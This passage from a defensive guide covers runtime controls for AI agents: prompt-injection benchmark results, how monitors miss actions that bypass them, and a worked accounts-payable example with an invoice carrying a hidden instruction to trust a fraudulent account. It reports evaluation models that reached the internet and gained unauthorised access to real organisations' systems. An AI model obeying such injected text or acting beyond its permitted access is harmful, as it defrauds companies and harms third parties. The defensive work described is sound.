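Tests of runtime controls usually report attack success, the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal, and task completion, the share of legitimate tasks the agent finishes. The most common test is AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, in which attacks arrive inside tool results. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, has open-ended tasks in which some legitimate instructions come from third parties.

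The table gives results published in 2026. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE, and Li and colleagues tested PACE, CaMeL and DataSentinel. PACE checks each call against the authority in the user's request and traces what may have influenced that call. DataSentinel and PIGuard detect injected text. The last row comes from *AutoDojo*, a paper about generating tests for defences.

| Benchmark and model | Control | Attack success, without → with | Task completion, without → with |
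|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | FORGE, rules on where arguments came from | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | FORGE, stricter information-flow rules | 14.1% → 0.6% | 83.7% → 33.2% |
| AgentDojo, gpt-5.6-luna | PACE | 100% → 8.1% | 73.8% → 72.1% |
| AgentDojo, gpt-5.6-luna | CaMeL | 100% → 36.1% | 73.8% → 57.0% |
| AgentDojo, gpt-5.6-luna | DataSentinel | 100% → 84.1% | 73.8% → 83.0% |
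| AgentDyn, gpt-5.6-luna | PACE | 19.5% → 0% | 74.8% → 73.6% |
| AgentDyn, gpt-5.6-luna | CaMeL | 19.5% → 0% | 74.8% → 0% |
| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-Pro | PIGuard | Below 10% → 0% | 89.5% → 54.4% |

Rows from different papers aren't directly comparable. Palumbo and colleagues averaged over all attacks, while Li and colleagues reported results for the type of attack that worked best against each control. The baseline agent in both FORGE rows also had a mild defence, which repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

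The two FORGE rows compare rules on arguments with stricter information-flow rules, which refuse any consequential action once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. The stricter rules reduced attack success by only a further 0.3 points, which is about the variation between repeated runs, and reduced task completion by another 29 points.

In 2025, CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% for an agent without a defence. In the newer tests, it completed 57% on AgentDojo and none on AgentDyn. *ActGov* (2026), a paper on another policy system, explains that AgentDyn is hard for defences of this type because a legitimate task often requires the agent to take the target of an action from something it reads, while ignoring malicious instructions in the same place. The accounts-payable agent works this way, taking invoice numbers and amounts from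 suppliers' emails. The 36.1% success rate of attacks on CaMeL is harder to explain, because an email cannot add a step to its plan. Li and colleagues tested CaMeL as a rival to their own system, so their configuration or way of counting success may have been unfavourable to it.

PACE appears to escape the trade-off, but its results also need caution. The version that Li and colleagues tested lets one of its two checks restore a call that the other has blocked, so it lacks the full formal guarantee. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, 30.8% of attacks in the worst group still succeeded against gpt-5.6-luna. In a smaller test of 1,167 cases on a different model, Qwen-3.8-27B, task completion on AgentDyn fell from 66.7% to 33.3%.

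On the smaller set, the influence check alone stopped every AgentDojo attack but cut completed tasks from 76.8% to 13.6%. The authority check alone also stopped every attack and left completion at 64.6%. Both results agree with the theory, since checking whether the user authorised a payment concerns only one call, whereas tracing influence means blocking many harmless calls.

Rules can also improve an agent's work. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on τ²-Bench, a simulation of customer service without attackers. Average task completion rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, although Gemini's airline score fell slightly. The gains came from tasks in which FORGE had blocked an action. FORGE gave the agent the reason for the refusal, and the agent often found a correct way to finish.

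### Rules and detectors on the same tasks

Aljumaily and colleagues compared rules, detectors and a combination of the two on the same 13 tasks, using two small, publicly downloadable models. They tested each control on each model in 156 runs with attacks and 78 without. The task-bound monitor in the table allows only the actions and arguments that the user's request needs. The detector is the same language model, prompted to look for injections, and is used with "spotlighting", which marks outside text as data.

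| Control | Attack success, 1.5B model | Completion, 1.5B model | Attack success, 7B model | Completion, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 50% | 86% | 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 59% | 55% | 100% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 10% | 37% | 0% | 100% |
| List of allowed tools | 42% | 78% | 67% | 99% |
| Task-bound monitor | 1% | 71% | 8% | 99% |
| Monitor, spotlighting and detector | 0% | 44% | 0% | 100% |

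The monitor blocked nearly all of the attacker's actions that the models proposed, but it did not make the models less susceptible to attack. With the monitor running, the smaller model still proposed the attacker's action in 64% of runs and the larger one in 84%. The monitor also raised the smaller model's task completion, because that model often broke the rules even without an attacker.

The monitor missed attacks on only one task, in which the agent was allowed to write a status report and the attacker made it write a false one. With the larger model, the attack succeeded every time on that task, which accounts for the 8% (one task in 13). A rule can check who writes which file, but not whether the contents are true. The detector stopped these attacks on the larger model. This is good evidence for using both kinds of control, though it comes from a single task and from models much weaker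 than the ones companies now deploy.

A list of allowed tools did poorly because most of the harm came through tools the agent needed. Checks on tool arguments did better, especially when they were written carefully. The researchers tried 33 variants of their attacks against each set of rules. The list of tools would have let 27 through, simple argument checks 18, more careful checks 6, and the task-bound monitor 1. A buyer who knows only that a product checks arguments can't tell whether it would miss 18 of these attacks or 6.

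*NetInjectBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer networks, found a similar order. Without a defence, the agents chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of attacked runs. A second language model acting as a judge reduced this to 10%, and a policy engine reduced it to zero. The share of runs with a useful action rose from 17% to 85% with the judge and 99% with the engine. The zero result assumes that attackers can't alter the records of who approved what. If they could, the engine would accept a false approval even when it applied its rule correctly.

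Nearly all of these figures come from fixed sets of attacks, and defences usually do much worse once attackers adapt to them.

### The delay

Evaluating a rule takes almost no time. With 32 agents running at once, FORGE's median decision took 0.19 milliseconds on the server and 0.72 milliseconds as measured by the agent's program. Tallam reports that the core of a different engine makes decisions in a few microseconds.

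Blocked actions cause a longer delay, because the agent has to call the model again to find another way. On AgentDojo, the average run took 5.93 seconds without FORGE, 7.70 seconds with its rules on arguments and 10.18 seconds with the stricter information-flow rules. A five-agent system that looked up drug information slowed from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds per question, because each new session needed its own approval before it could query the database. The cost of model calls also rose from 5.9 to 7.1 cents. A company that wants a faster agent can therefore start by checking how often its rules refuse legitimate work.

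Human approval is slower still. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, adding human review of any action that untrusted text might have influenced to the task-bound monitor reduced average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale. It also produced an average of 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task. At that rate, an agent handling 200 invoices a day would send clerks about 114 approval requests.

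### When an action avoids the check

All of these results, including Ferrando's proof that blocking prevents harm, assume that the control observes the action. In the proof, the rule holds at the start because nothing has taken effect. The monitor releases an action only after checking that the rule will still hold, and a refused action changes nothing, so the rule holds after every step. If a single action avoids the monitor, the proof no longer applies, because the monitor's record of what has taken effect is then wrong.

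Finding every route takes a lot of work. Fred Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them "buried deep within the bowels" of the system, and that a rule about sending has to cover them all. In FORGE's tests on AgentDojo, for example, after the researchers discounted attacks whose tool calls FORGE had blocked completely, about 0.2% still succeeded. These worked through the agent's final written answer, which didn't pass through the monitor in that setup.

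Anthropic described a far more serious gap on 30 July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. A misconfiguration had left an internet connection open in an environment where Anthropic was testing its models' hacking skills. Both Anthropic and the outside company that ran the environment believed it was offline, and the instructions told the models so. In six runs, models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest of these runs dated from April, but Anthropic didn't find them until July, when it reviewed 141,006 runs. The two organisations it had managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions.

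The models' task was to break into a simulated target, so we can infer little from these incidents about what an ordinary office agent would do. They are strong evidence, however, that untested boundaries can fail. The models were told they had no internet access, but nothing blocked it, and they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic concludes that checking every internet path beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem. It also says that the safeguards on its public models, which it had switched off for the tests, would have blocked this behaviour, but no outside reviewer had confirmed this when it published the account.

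Closing unintended connections isn't enough when an agent needs the internet for its work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic mentions a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which a model deliberately given internet access took unauthorised actions online. Stopping those actions without removing that access would have required a rule about which systems the model could interact with.

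### Two controls that fail together

Since every control misses something, companies usually combine several. Suppose a policy engine and a detector each miss 10% of attacks. People often multiply the two rates and conclude that only 1% will get past both, but the correct calculation is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

The second factor is 10% only if the controls fail independently, meaning an attack that gets past the first is no more likely than any other to get past the second.

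| Share of the first control's misses that the second also misses | Attacks that get past both | Out of 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% | 100 |
| 30% | 3% | 300 |
| 50% | 5% | 500 |
| 100% | 10% | 1,000 |

In every row, each control misses 10% of attacks when tested alone, so separate test results can't distinguish between the rows. Testers have to run the second control on the attacks that the first one missed, and they need many such attacks. On the smaller model in the study by Aljumaily and colleagues, the monitor let through two of 156 attacks, while the detector and spotlighting together let through about 10%. If their failures were independent, all three combined would have let through 0.2 attacks on average. The combination let through none, but so few attacks got past the monitor that this result is almost no evidence about independence.

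Multiplying also assumes that an action blocked by either control stays blocked. In PACE, however, the authority check can restore a call that the influence check has blocked. On AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded with the influence check alone, but the agent completed no tasks. Adding the authority check raised task completion to 36.7% and attack success to 1.7%. The gain in completed tasks may be worth the lost protection.

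Reducing a reviewer's workload can make the review depend on another control. In one of Aljumaily and colleagues' simulations, a reviewer had to approve every high-severity action, as well as milder ones that untrusted text might have influenced. To reduce the workload, the researchers raised the severity threshold, so that actions below it reached the reviewer only if the tracking of untrusted text flagged them. When that tracking failed completely, severe actions got through in 7.7% of episodes, compared with 1.7% under the original threshold.

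Controls can also fail together when they rely on the same information. Once a criminal has changed a supplier's account number in the finance system, the policy engine and a clerk who checks the agent's draft against that record will both accept the wrong number.

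## From threat model to running controls: one agent worked through

A rule could stop the payment to the criminal's account by requiring evidence the criminal hadn't tampered with, such as a phone call to the supplier on a number the company has used for years. The accounts-payable agent shows how a team gets from a threat like this to a rule, a check, a log entry and a test. All figures for the agent and its company are invented.

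### What the agent should not be given

The company first decides which abilities to leave out. Government agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This advice comes from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (announced in CISA, 2026).

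One of their hypothetical scenarios is close to the accounts-payable agent. An organisation lets an agent handle procurement approvals and gives it wide access to financial systems, email and contracts, but reviews these permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity.

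Paying suppliers is not a low-risk task, so the company splits it between the agent and its staff. The agent matches invoices to orders and drafts payments, because a clerk can delete a wrong draft. Staff handle the steps that are hard to undo.

| Ability | Does the agent get it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the shared mailbox | Yes, but it cannot delete or forward email | The invoices arrive there |
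| Look up purchase orders | Only those of the supplier in the current case | An injected instruction can't collect other suppliers' prices |
| Draft a payment | Yes, but the tool has no field for a bank account | The finance system fills in the account on file |
| Send email | Only to the supplier's address on file | The agent sometimes has to ask for a missing order number |
| Release a payment | No | The bank may be unable to recover the money |
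| Edit supplier records | No | One false account number redirects every later payment |
| Change its own rules, permissions or logs | No | An attacker could use this to remove the other limits |

Leaving the account field out of the payment tool is safer than checking its value. *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money*, a post by Eftsure, which sells payment-fraud protection, describes a hypothetical invoice whose notes field instructs an agent to update the supplier's bank account. The agent in this section has no tool for updating bank accounts, and its payment tool can't accept the new number even if the model tries to follow the instruction.

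Tallam describes a bank's agent that does have tools to update payees and start transfers. He would treat each transfer as irreversible and require a person's approval first. This matches the "maker-checker" practice in finance, where one person prepares a payment and another approves it, and the accounts-payable agent can only prepare payments.

Even this reduced agent doesn't fully follow the agencies' advice, because purchase orders contain confidential prices. If the company goes ahead, someone should sign off on that risk. The agencies also suggest considering alternatives to an agent. For example, large suppliers could enter invoices in a web form with fixed fields, and an ordinary program could match them without a language model. The rest of the example covers the invoices that still arrive by email.

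### Applying the Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick test of what remains. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

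The rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta", but its third property is wider, so an agent that can delete records but cannot send anything out still has property C. If a task needs all three properties in the same session, Meta calls for human approval of the agent's actions or "another reliable means of validation".

The accounts-payable agent reads suppliers' emails (A), looks up confidential orders (B), and drafts payments, sends replies and stores notes (C). The company can't remove B, because the agent needs the orders to check an invoice. Accepting email only from known suppliers, much as Meta's example email assistant reads only messages from trustworthy senders, wouldn't fully remove A, because a criminal who took over a supplier's mailbox would still get through. The company therefore has to restrict C.

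Meta allows an agent to switch between pairs of properties during a session if the switch breaks the attack path. In its example, an agent uses the internet without access to private data, then loses the ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. The company adapts this idea. At the start of a case, the agent sees only the supplier's email and can reply with a question in its own words. Once it opens an order or a stored note, the host replaces the reply tool with one that can send only three fixed messages, such as "We have received your invoice."

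The result still falls short of a strict reading of the rule, because the agent creates most drafts without a person reviewing them. The company relies on its policy rules as the other means of validation, so it has to show that they work. Meta also warns that a design can satisfy the Rule of Two and still fail because a user blindly confirms a warning, and that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. For example, an agent could cause a loss without any attacker by reading £1,240 as £12,400.

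### Five threats and their rules

A full analysis with a method such as MAESTRO would produce a longer list, but five threats are enough to illustrate the process. The first, business email compromise, is the most familiar to accountants. Criminals impersonate a business contact or take over the contact's email account, often to redirect a payment. IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, puts losses from this fraud in 2025 at $3 billion.

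The first table turns each threat into a rule, a place to check it and a record.

| Threat | Rule that must hold | Interception point | Event recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An email changes a supplier's bank details | Money goes only to an account that is unchanged since the agent's launch or that a clerk has confirmed by phone | Before the payment tool runs, and again in the finance system before release | Order, amount, account, date of last change, call record, verdict |
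| 2. Data goes to an outsider | Once the agent has opened an order or note, it sends only fixed messages to the address on file | Before any tool that can send something outside | Recipient, message, and every order and note the agent had read |
| 3. A false supplier record enters memory | A note holds only a contact name, a language and a delivery site, with the source of each | Before the memory tool writes | Old value, new value, source email, and each session that later reads the note |
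| 4. A credential allows too much | The agent's credential can read one supplier's orders and create drafts for 15 minutes | Inside the finance system, on every request | The case and person it serves, every request, every refusal |
| 5. An approver clicks through | Nobody reviews more than 30 payments a day, or approves a payment to an account they entered | After a hold, before the draft goes ahead | Reviewer, facts shown, decision, time taken |

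The second gives each rule a test, an owner and a statement of what can still go wrong.

| Threat | Test and expected result | Owner | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bank details | Change a test supplier's account without a phone call, then submit a matching invoice. Expect a hold. | Accounts-payable manager | The criminal also controls the supplier's old phone number |
| 2. Data to an outsider | After an order lookup, request a free-text reply, then a fixed message to a new address. Expect two denials. | Purchasing manager | Someone inside the supplier's mailbox reads the fixed messages |
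| 3. False record | Try to store "all invoices pre-approved". Expect a denial, and no such note in the next session. | Agent's lead developer | A false contact name or delivery site |
| 4. Credential | Use the credential without the agent to edit a supplier and release a payment. Expect two refusals. | Finance-system administrator | A thief can create false drafts for up to 15 minutes |
| 5. Approver | Put a planted false invoice among the real reviews. Expect the clerk to reject it. | Finance director | Clerks still miss some |

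The owners are responsible for rules rather than tools. *Mapping the Agent Before Anyone Attacks It* (Stevens, 2026) examines a similar agent that reads support tickets, queries a database and sends email. Stevens observes that each tool usually has an owner and an access review, while the chain between tools often has neither. In the accounts-payable agent, the purchasing manager is therefore responsible for every way prices could leave the company, whichever tool the agent uses.

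The check for the second threat also covers more than email. In an example from Tallam, a company requires approval before an agent emails outsiders, but the agent adds an outsider to a meeting, and the invitation sends them the details. He recommends attaching the rule to the ability to send information out, so that it applies to both email and calendar tools. Developers then have to label each new tool with what it can do. If they forget, the safest default is to refuse to start the agent.

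For the third threat, an article in SC Media from the security firm Sophos recommends logging each write to memory as a security event. The company that runs the accounts-payable agent also restricts notes to set fields, so the agent can't record an email's claim that a supplier's invoices no longer need checking. This restriction also keeps the agent from remembering useful facts that the designers didn't foresee.

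#### Why the finance system checks the credential

A policy check inside the agent program controls what a misled model can do, but not what someone can do with a stolen credential. Stevens assumes that any code running in the agent's process can use any credential the agent holds, so he blocks a dangerous database tool through the account's permissions as well as checking the model's calls. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) also notes that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions someone has authorised.

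The accounts-payable agent's credential names the case and the person the agent is serving. The finance system checks every request against both, including any that bypass the agent program. A separate process could also hold the credential and make the call, so the agent would choose only the tool and its arguments. SC Media calls this a sealed tool but found no single project that fully provides one, so the company would have to assemble it.

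Each log entry also needs to identify the rules in force at the time. AgenticRei, the policy engine that Joshi and colleagues built, stores a fingerprint of the loaded policies with every decision, so an investigator can tell whether the engine applied today's rule or last month's. Its log records field names but not their contents, which would not be enough here because someone tracing a stolen payment needs the account number.

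### The bank-details rule

The rule takes its facts from the finance system. It uses only the account number printed on the invoice from the email, and only to raise a question.

```
run before create_draft, and again before release:

  record = finance_system.lookup(order_number)
  if record is missing or the lookup fails:
      DENY

  same      = invoice shows no account,
              or shows record.account
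  unchanged = record.account has not changed since launch
  confirmed = a call record exists for record.account,
              and the phone number predates the change,
              and the caller did not enter the change

  if same and (unchanged or confirmed):
      ALLOW
  otherwise:
      HOLD for a clerk
```

The order of the verdicts follows an approval pattern in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026). Rules that forbid an action come first, then rules that allow it, and anything left over, including situations nobody foresaw, goes to a clerk. "ALLOW" clears the action under this rule only. A separate rule still holds any invoice that differs from its order by more than 2% or exceeds £20,000.

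*How Secure Is Data in Automated AP Systems?*, a post by the AI automation vendor EverWorker, recommends confirming a new account by calling a number already on file instead of one in the request. The conditions on the call address two ways to get around this advice. A criminal might first ask the company to update the phone number, so the number must predate the account change. An employee who entered a false account might claim to have checked it, so someone else must make the call.

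A simpler version would trust any account that had stayed the same for 30 days, but a criminal who got a false number into the system would only have to wait a month to beat it.

#### A malicious invoice

On Monday, a criminal who has been reading a packaging supplier's email writes to the finance department in the supplier's name. An employee changes the account on file to one ending in 4471 without phoning anyone. On Wednesday, the criminal sends an invoice for £9,600.

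1. The agent reads the invoice, which cites a real order, 8120, and shows the account ending in 4471. A note in small white type tells the agent that the bank has verified the account and that payment is due today.
2. The agent finds order 8120. The amount matches, and the agent proposes a draft payment.
3. The host pauses the call and runs the rule. The account on the invoice is the same as the one on file, so `same` is true.
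4. The account changed on Monday, so `unchanged` is false. There is no call record, so `confirmed` is false too. The note has no effect, because the agent's credential can't create call records.
5. The rule returns "HOLD". A clerk sees that the account is two days old and that nobody has confirmed it.
6. The clerk phones the supplier on a number that has been on file since 2023. The supplier hasn't changed banks. The clerk rejects the draft, and the company restores the old account.

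The agent may have believed the note completely, but the rule didn't depend on what the agent believed.

If the employee had ignored Monday's email, the old account would still be on file. The account number on the invoice wouldn't match it, so the rule would hold the invoice. Even if a clerk approved the invoice by mistake, the money would go to the real supplier.

#### An honest invoice

A cleaning company really does change banks. On Tuesday, one clerk enters its new account, ending in 0356. Another clerk calls the company on its old phone number, confirms the change and records the call. On Thursday, the company sends an invoice for £3,150, and the agent proposes a draft.

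The account on the invoice matches the one on file. That account has changed since launch, but the call record lists this exact account, the phone number predates the change, and the caller was not the person who made the change. The rule therefore allows the draft without a clerk's review. If the invoice had arrived before the phone call, the rule would have held it, and the supplier might have waited an extra day to be paid.

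The rule runs again before release because days can pass between a draft and a payment. In that time, a criminal who has waited for a correct draft could have someone change the account. The release happens outside the agent's loop, so the finance system has to run the second check itself. An agent security product that monitors only the agent's tool calls would miss the release.

### Tests that can fail

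A test can pass for the wrong reason. Suppose the team tests the second threat by sending the agent an email that asks for another supplier's prices. If the model ignores the request, nothing leaks and the test passes, even if somebody has switched off the rule on replies. With a later model or a more persuasive email, the prices might leak.

The team therefore submits the forbidden tool call directly to the host, as if the model had already made it. The team then repeats the test in a copy of the system with the rule switched off. If the test still passes, it isn't testing the rule. The team also needs attacks that go through the whole system, starting with an email, because direct calls can't show whether the agent has a route around the host.

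The bank-details rule needs at least four tests of its own, covering an unconfirmed change, a call by the person who entered the change, a call to a new phone number, and a failed lookup. It also needs a test with the cleaning company's invoice, which should pass, to catch a broken rule that holds every payment.

### How much can one clerk review?

The company receives 400 invoices a day and its rules hold 6% of them. At three minutes each, the reviews take a little over an hour:

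400 × 0.06 = 24 reviews a day

24 × 3 = 72 minutes a day

Four of the 24 are held because of a question about the bank account, 12 because they differ too much from the order, and eight because they exceed £20,000. These figures are averages. If 900 invoices arrive on a busy day at the end of the month, the same rules hold 54 of them, and reviewing those takes 162 minutes. Because each person is limited to 30 reviews, a second clerk has to help or some payments have to wait.

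The limit exists because people stop reading permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of them. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

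Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers also had less to lose because they weren't working on their own code. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved actions one at a time did better but still let through 40.3% of the overreaching actions they saw. Clerks checking payments might do better or worse than these participants. The large gap between the two studies is a good reason for the company to measure its own clerks.

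Planted invoices can do that, but a small test proves little. If a clerk catches all 20 planted invoices, the clerk's true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

Tightening a rule can make matters worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that the second may be less safe because the reviewer starts approving by habit. The paper's results come from modelling rather than a study of people, but simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose the current rules hold 80% of malicious invoices and a clerk with 24 reviews catches 60% of those. Stricter rules hold 95% but produce 120 reviews, and the tired clerk catches 30%:

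- current rules: 0.80 × 0.60 = 48% of malicious invoices stopped
- stricter rules: 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5% stopped

The stricter rules would also take six hours of review a day instead of 72 minutes.

The approval screen should also show the clerk what the action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that approval prompts often show a command without its effect on the user's files. A screen that showed only "create_draft, order 8120" would have the same flaw. The clerk needs to read that £9,600 would go to a two-day-old account that nobody has confirmed. Those facts should come from the finance system, because an agent that has read a malicious email could write a harmless-looking summary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks using such summaries, as well as attacks designed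 to tire reviewers.

An automated check could take over some of the clerk's work. Anthropic's check caught 89% of the same dangerous commands and isn't subject to fatigue. Willison thinks it is a better solution than constant prompts but points out that it misses 11%. Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems. Payments to new accounts are high-stakes changes of this kind.

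### What a looser rule costs

After a few months, somebody will ask whether the clerk needs 72 minutes a day. The table shows three ways to reduce that time.

| Change | Reviews a day | Minutes a day | What would now pass without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 | Overcharges of up to 2% |
| Allow a 5% difference from the order | 17 | 51 | Overcharges of up to 5%, or £500 on a £10,000 order |
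| Raise the limit from £20,000 to £50,000 | 18 | 54 | Larger invoices that match a false or mistaken order |
| Drop the bank-details rule | 20 | 60 | Payments to accounts that a criminal has changed |

Allowing a 5% difference saves the most time, and its cost is limited on each invoice, though a supplier who discovered the margin could use it every month. The accounts-payable manager should keep the bank-details rule, because dropping it saves only 12 minutes a day. That is 50 hours over 250 working days, or £1,500 at £30 an hour. One fraudulent payment of £18,000, which is below the £20,000 limit, would cancel 12 years of savings. If the review caught only half of such frauds, dropping the rule would break even at one attempt every six years.

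A long run of approvals is a poor reason to loosen a rule. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on reviewing what their agents had done because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The paper concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or the need to keep moving, rather than growing trust. The company would learn more from the planted invoices and from how many of the clerk's rejections turned out to be right.

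Rules also loosen without anyone deciding to loosen them. Joshi and colleagues cite an account of financial companies that relaxed an agent's confirmation requirements a little at a time, until a system that began as a cautious pilot had far more power but the same oversight. To prevent this, the company treats every change to a limit as a change to the threat model. The rule's owner has to sign each change and restate the residual risk.

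### Returning to the threat model

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend starting with low-risk tasks and reassessing an agent against threat models as they change. They also recommend prioritising the review of cases where a guardrail fires or a person refuses an action. Help Net Security's *Engineering trust*, by a security lead for Fitbit's health coach, adds automated attacks on the whole agent, including its defences, to find ways to strengthen those defences.

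The company links each kind of event to one part of the threat model. Reopening the entire model after every alert would take too long, and people would soon stop doing it.

| What happens | Part of the threat model to reopen | Change | Test added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert: the memory check refuses nine notes from one supplier's emails in a week | The trust boundary between email and memory | The agent picks delivery sites from the company's own list | Try to store a delivery site that contains an instruction |
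| Near miss: a clerk notices that two suppliers share a bank account | The assumption that every account on file at launch was genuine | The bank-details rule holds a payment if another supplier has the same account | Give two test suppliers one account and submit an invoice |
| New tool: the agent can book delivery slots in a calendar | The list of ways to send information outside | The rule on replies also covers invitations | After an order lookup, invite an outsider and put a price in the invitation |

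In the first row, the alert shows that the control is working, but someone should still read the nine notes. Suppose they find that the attacker had started hiding instructions in the name of a delivery site, which is one of the three permitted fields. The next attempt might succeed, so the team closes that field first.

The near miss exposes a fault in the bank-details rule. The rule trusts any account that hasn't changed since launch, so it would have gone on paying a fake supplier that was already in the system. The Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* mentions one sign of this fraud, which is a bogus vendor sharing a bank account with another supposed vendor. It also advises companies to keep their supplier lists as small as possible.

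While the team investigates, it can temporarily remove the affected ability, for example by holding every payment to the two suppliers. Then it adds the new condition and reruns all the old tests, because a change that stops one fraud may also block the cleaning company's legitimate invoice. Some honest suppliers share an account, such as two branches of one business. If the new condition holds two more invoices a day, the clerk's daily reviews rise from 24 to 26 and take 78 minutes, and the accounts-payable manager has to find the extra six minutes.

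## Building or buying runtime controls

The company that runs the accounts-payable agent has rules, tests and owners for its five threats, but it still needs software that can pause a payment, run the bank-details rule and record the verdict. It can buy much of that software or get it free, but none of these products comes with the company's own rules. TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk* cites a projection by the research firm Forrester that spending on off-the-shelf AI governance software will reach $15.8 billion by 2030, more than four times the 2024 figure.

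### What to buy and what to write

| Part | What a team can usually buy or adopt | What the company writes for the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | An isolated place to run the agent and its tools | The list of systems the agent has to reach |
| Identity | A service that issues, checks and withdraws credentials | The rule that a credential covers one supplier's orders for 15 minutes |
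| Policy engine | Software that evaluates rules and returns a verdict | The bank-details rule, and the limits of 2% and £20,000 |
| Logging | Storage, search and tamper-evident records | The facts each entry needs, such as when an account last changed |
| Classifier | Detection of card numbers and familiar injections | Labels for confidential orders, and the score at which a clerk should look |
| Testing tools | Collections of known attacks | Test suppliers, test invoices and the expected verdicts |

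The right-hand column depends on facts about the company and choices that only the company can make. A vendor can supply a template for confirming new bank details by phone, but it doesn't know where the company keeps its call records. Even a vendor that read every purchase order couldn't work out how large an overcharge the company will tolerate to save a clerk's time.

Short rules also need review by someone who knows what the business intended. *Understanding Cedar policies*, from Amazon Web Services, gives the example of a refund tool that only a user named John may use, and only for refunds of $500 or less. The sample rule permits only amounts below 500, so the policy engine would always refuse a refund of exactly $500. A test with a $500 refund would reveal the mismatch, but only if the person writing the test knew the intended limit.

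Some parts combine bought and built software. An ordinary policy engine has no memory of earlier requests, so Tallam suggests keeping an existing policy language for decisions about single requests and wrapping it in new software that tracks the session and the chain of delegation. A team that follows this advice buys the engine and builds the wrapper, which is harder to get right.

### Where each kind of product sits

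Agent Security Index, a small online directory still in beta, listed 102 tools in November 2026. It sorts them into prompt filters, tool gateways and scanners, runtime platforms, attack-testing tools, identity systems, and logging tools. A product's category doesn't determine where it runs. AMTSO (2026), a standards body for security testing, has drafted guidelines for testing such products that cover controls inside an agent platform, proxies, libraries inside the agent, and components on the user's device. A control's position limits which actions it can detect and stop.

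| Source of the control | Where it usually sits | What it can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent platform | In the platform's own loop or gateway | Tool calls and identities on that platform | Other agents, and tools that the agent reaches by another route |
| Independent gateway or monitor | Between agent and tools, on the device, or behind a platform's hook | Activity from several platforms | Whatever a platform doesn't send it |
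| Open-source toolkit | Inside the agent's program or beside it | Whatever the developers pass to it | Actions the developers forgot to route through it |

Platforms have an advantage because they already handle the agent's identity and permissions. In October 2026, Microsoft announced "Dynamic Permissions", which give an agent only the authority its approved task needs and can expire when the task ends. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions* (2026) adds that an agent can't obtain authority its user lacks. Microsoft is also extending its discovery tools to 60 types of local agent, including rivals' coding agents, so a platform's controls may reach beyond the platform.

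Sellers of independent products object that security teams shouldn't depend on the hooks each platform offers. Netzilo, for example, claims to give every agent the same monitoring and enforcement wherever it runs, according to Help Net Security's *Netzilo adds runtime governance for AI agents across major platforms* (2026). A company with agents on four platforms has good reason to want this, but should test the claim on each one.

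### What current products block and what they only record

AWS offers a policy engine in Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. According to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the engine checks every action that goes through the service's gateway. An action goes ahead only if at least one policy permits it and no policy forbids it.

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that an administrator can set both individual policies and the whole engine to either enforce or only log. The engine's setting takes precedence, so a policy in "ACTIVE" mode blocks nothing while the engine only logs. The list of policies is also easy to misread, because in AWS's sample output a policy that only logs has the status "ACTIVE", and a separate field shows that it doesn't enforce.

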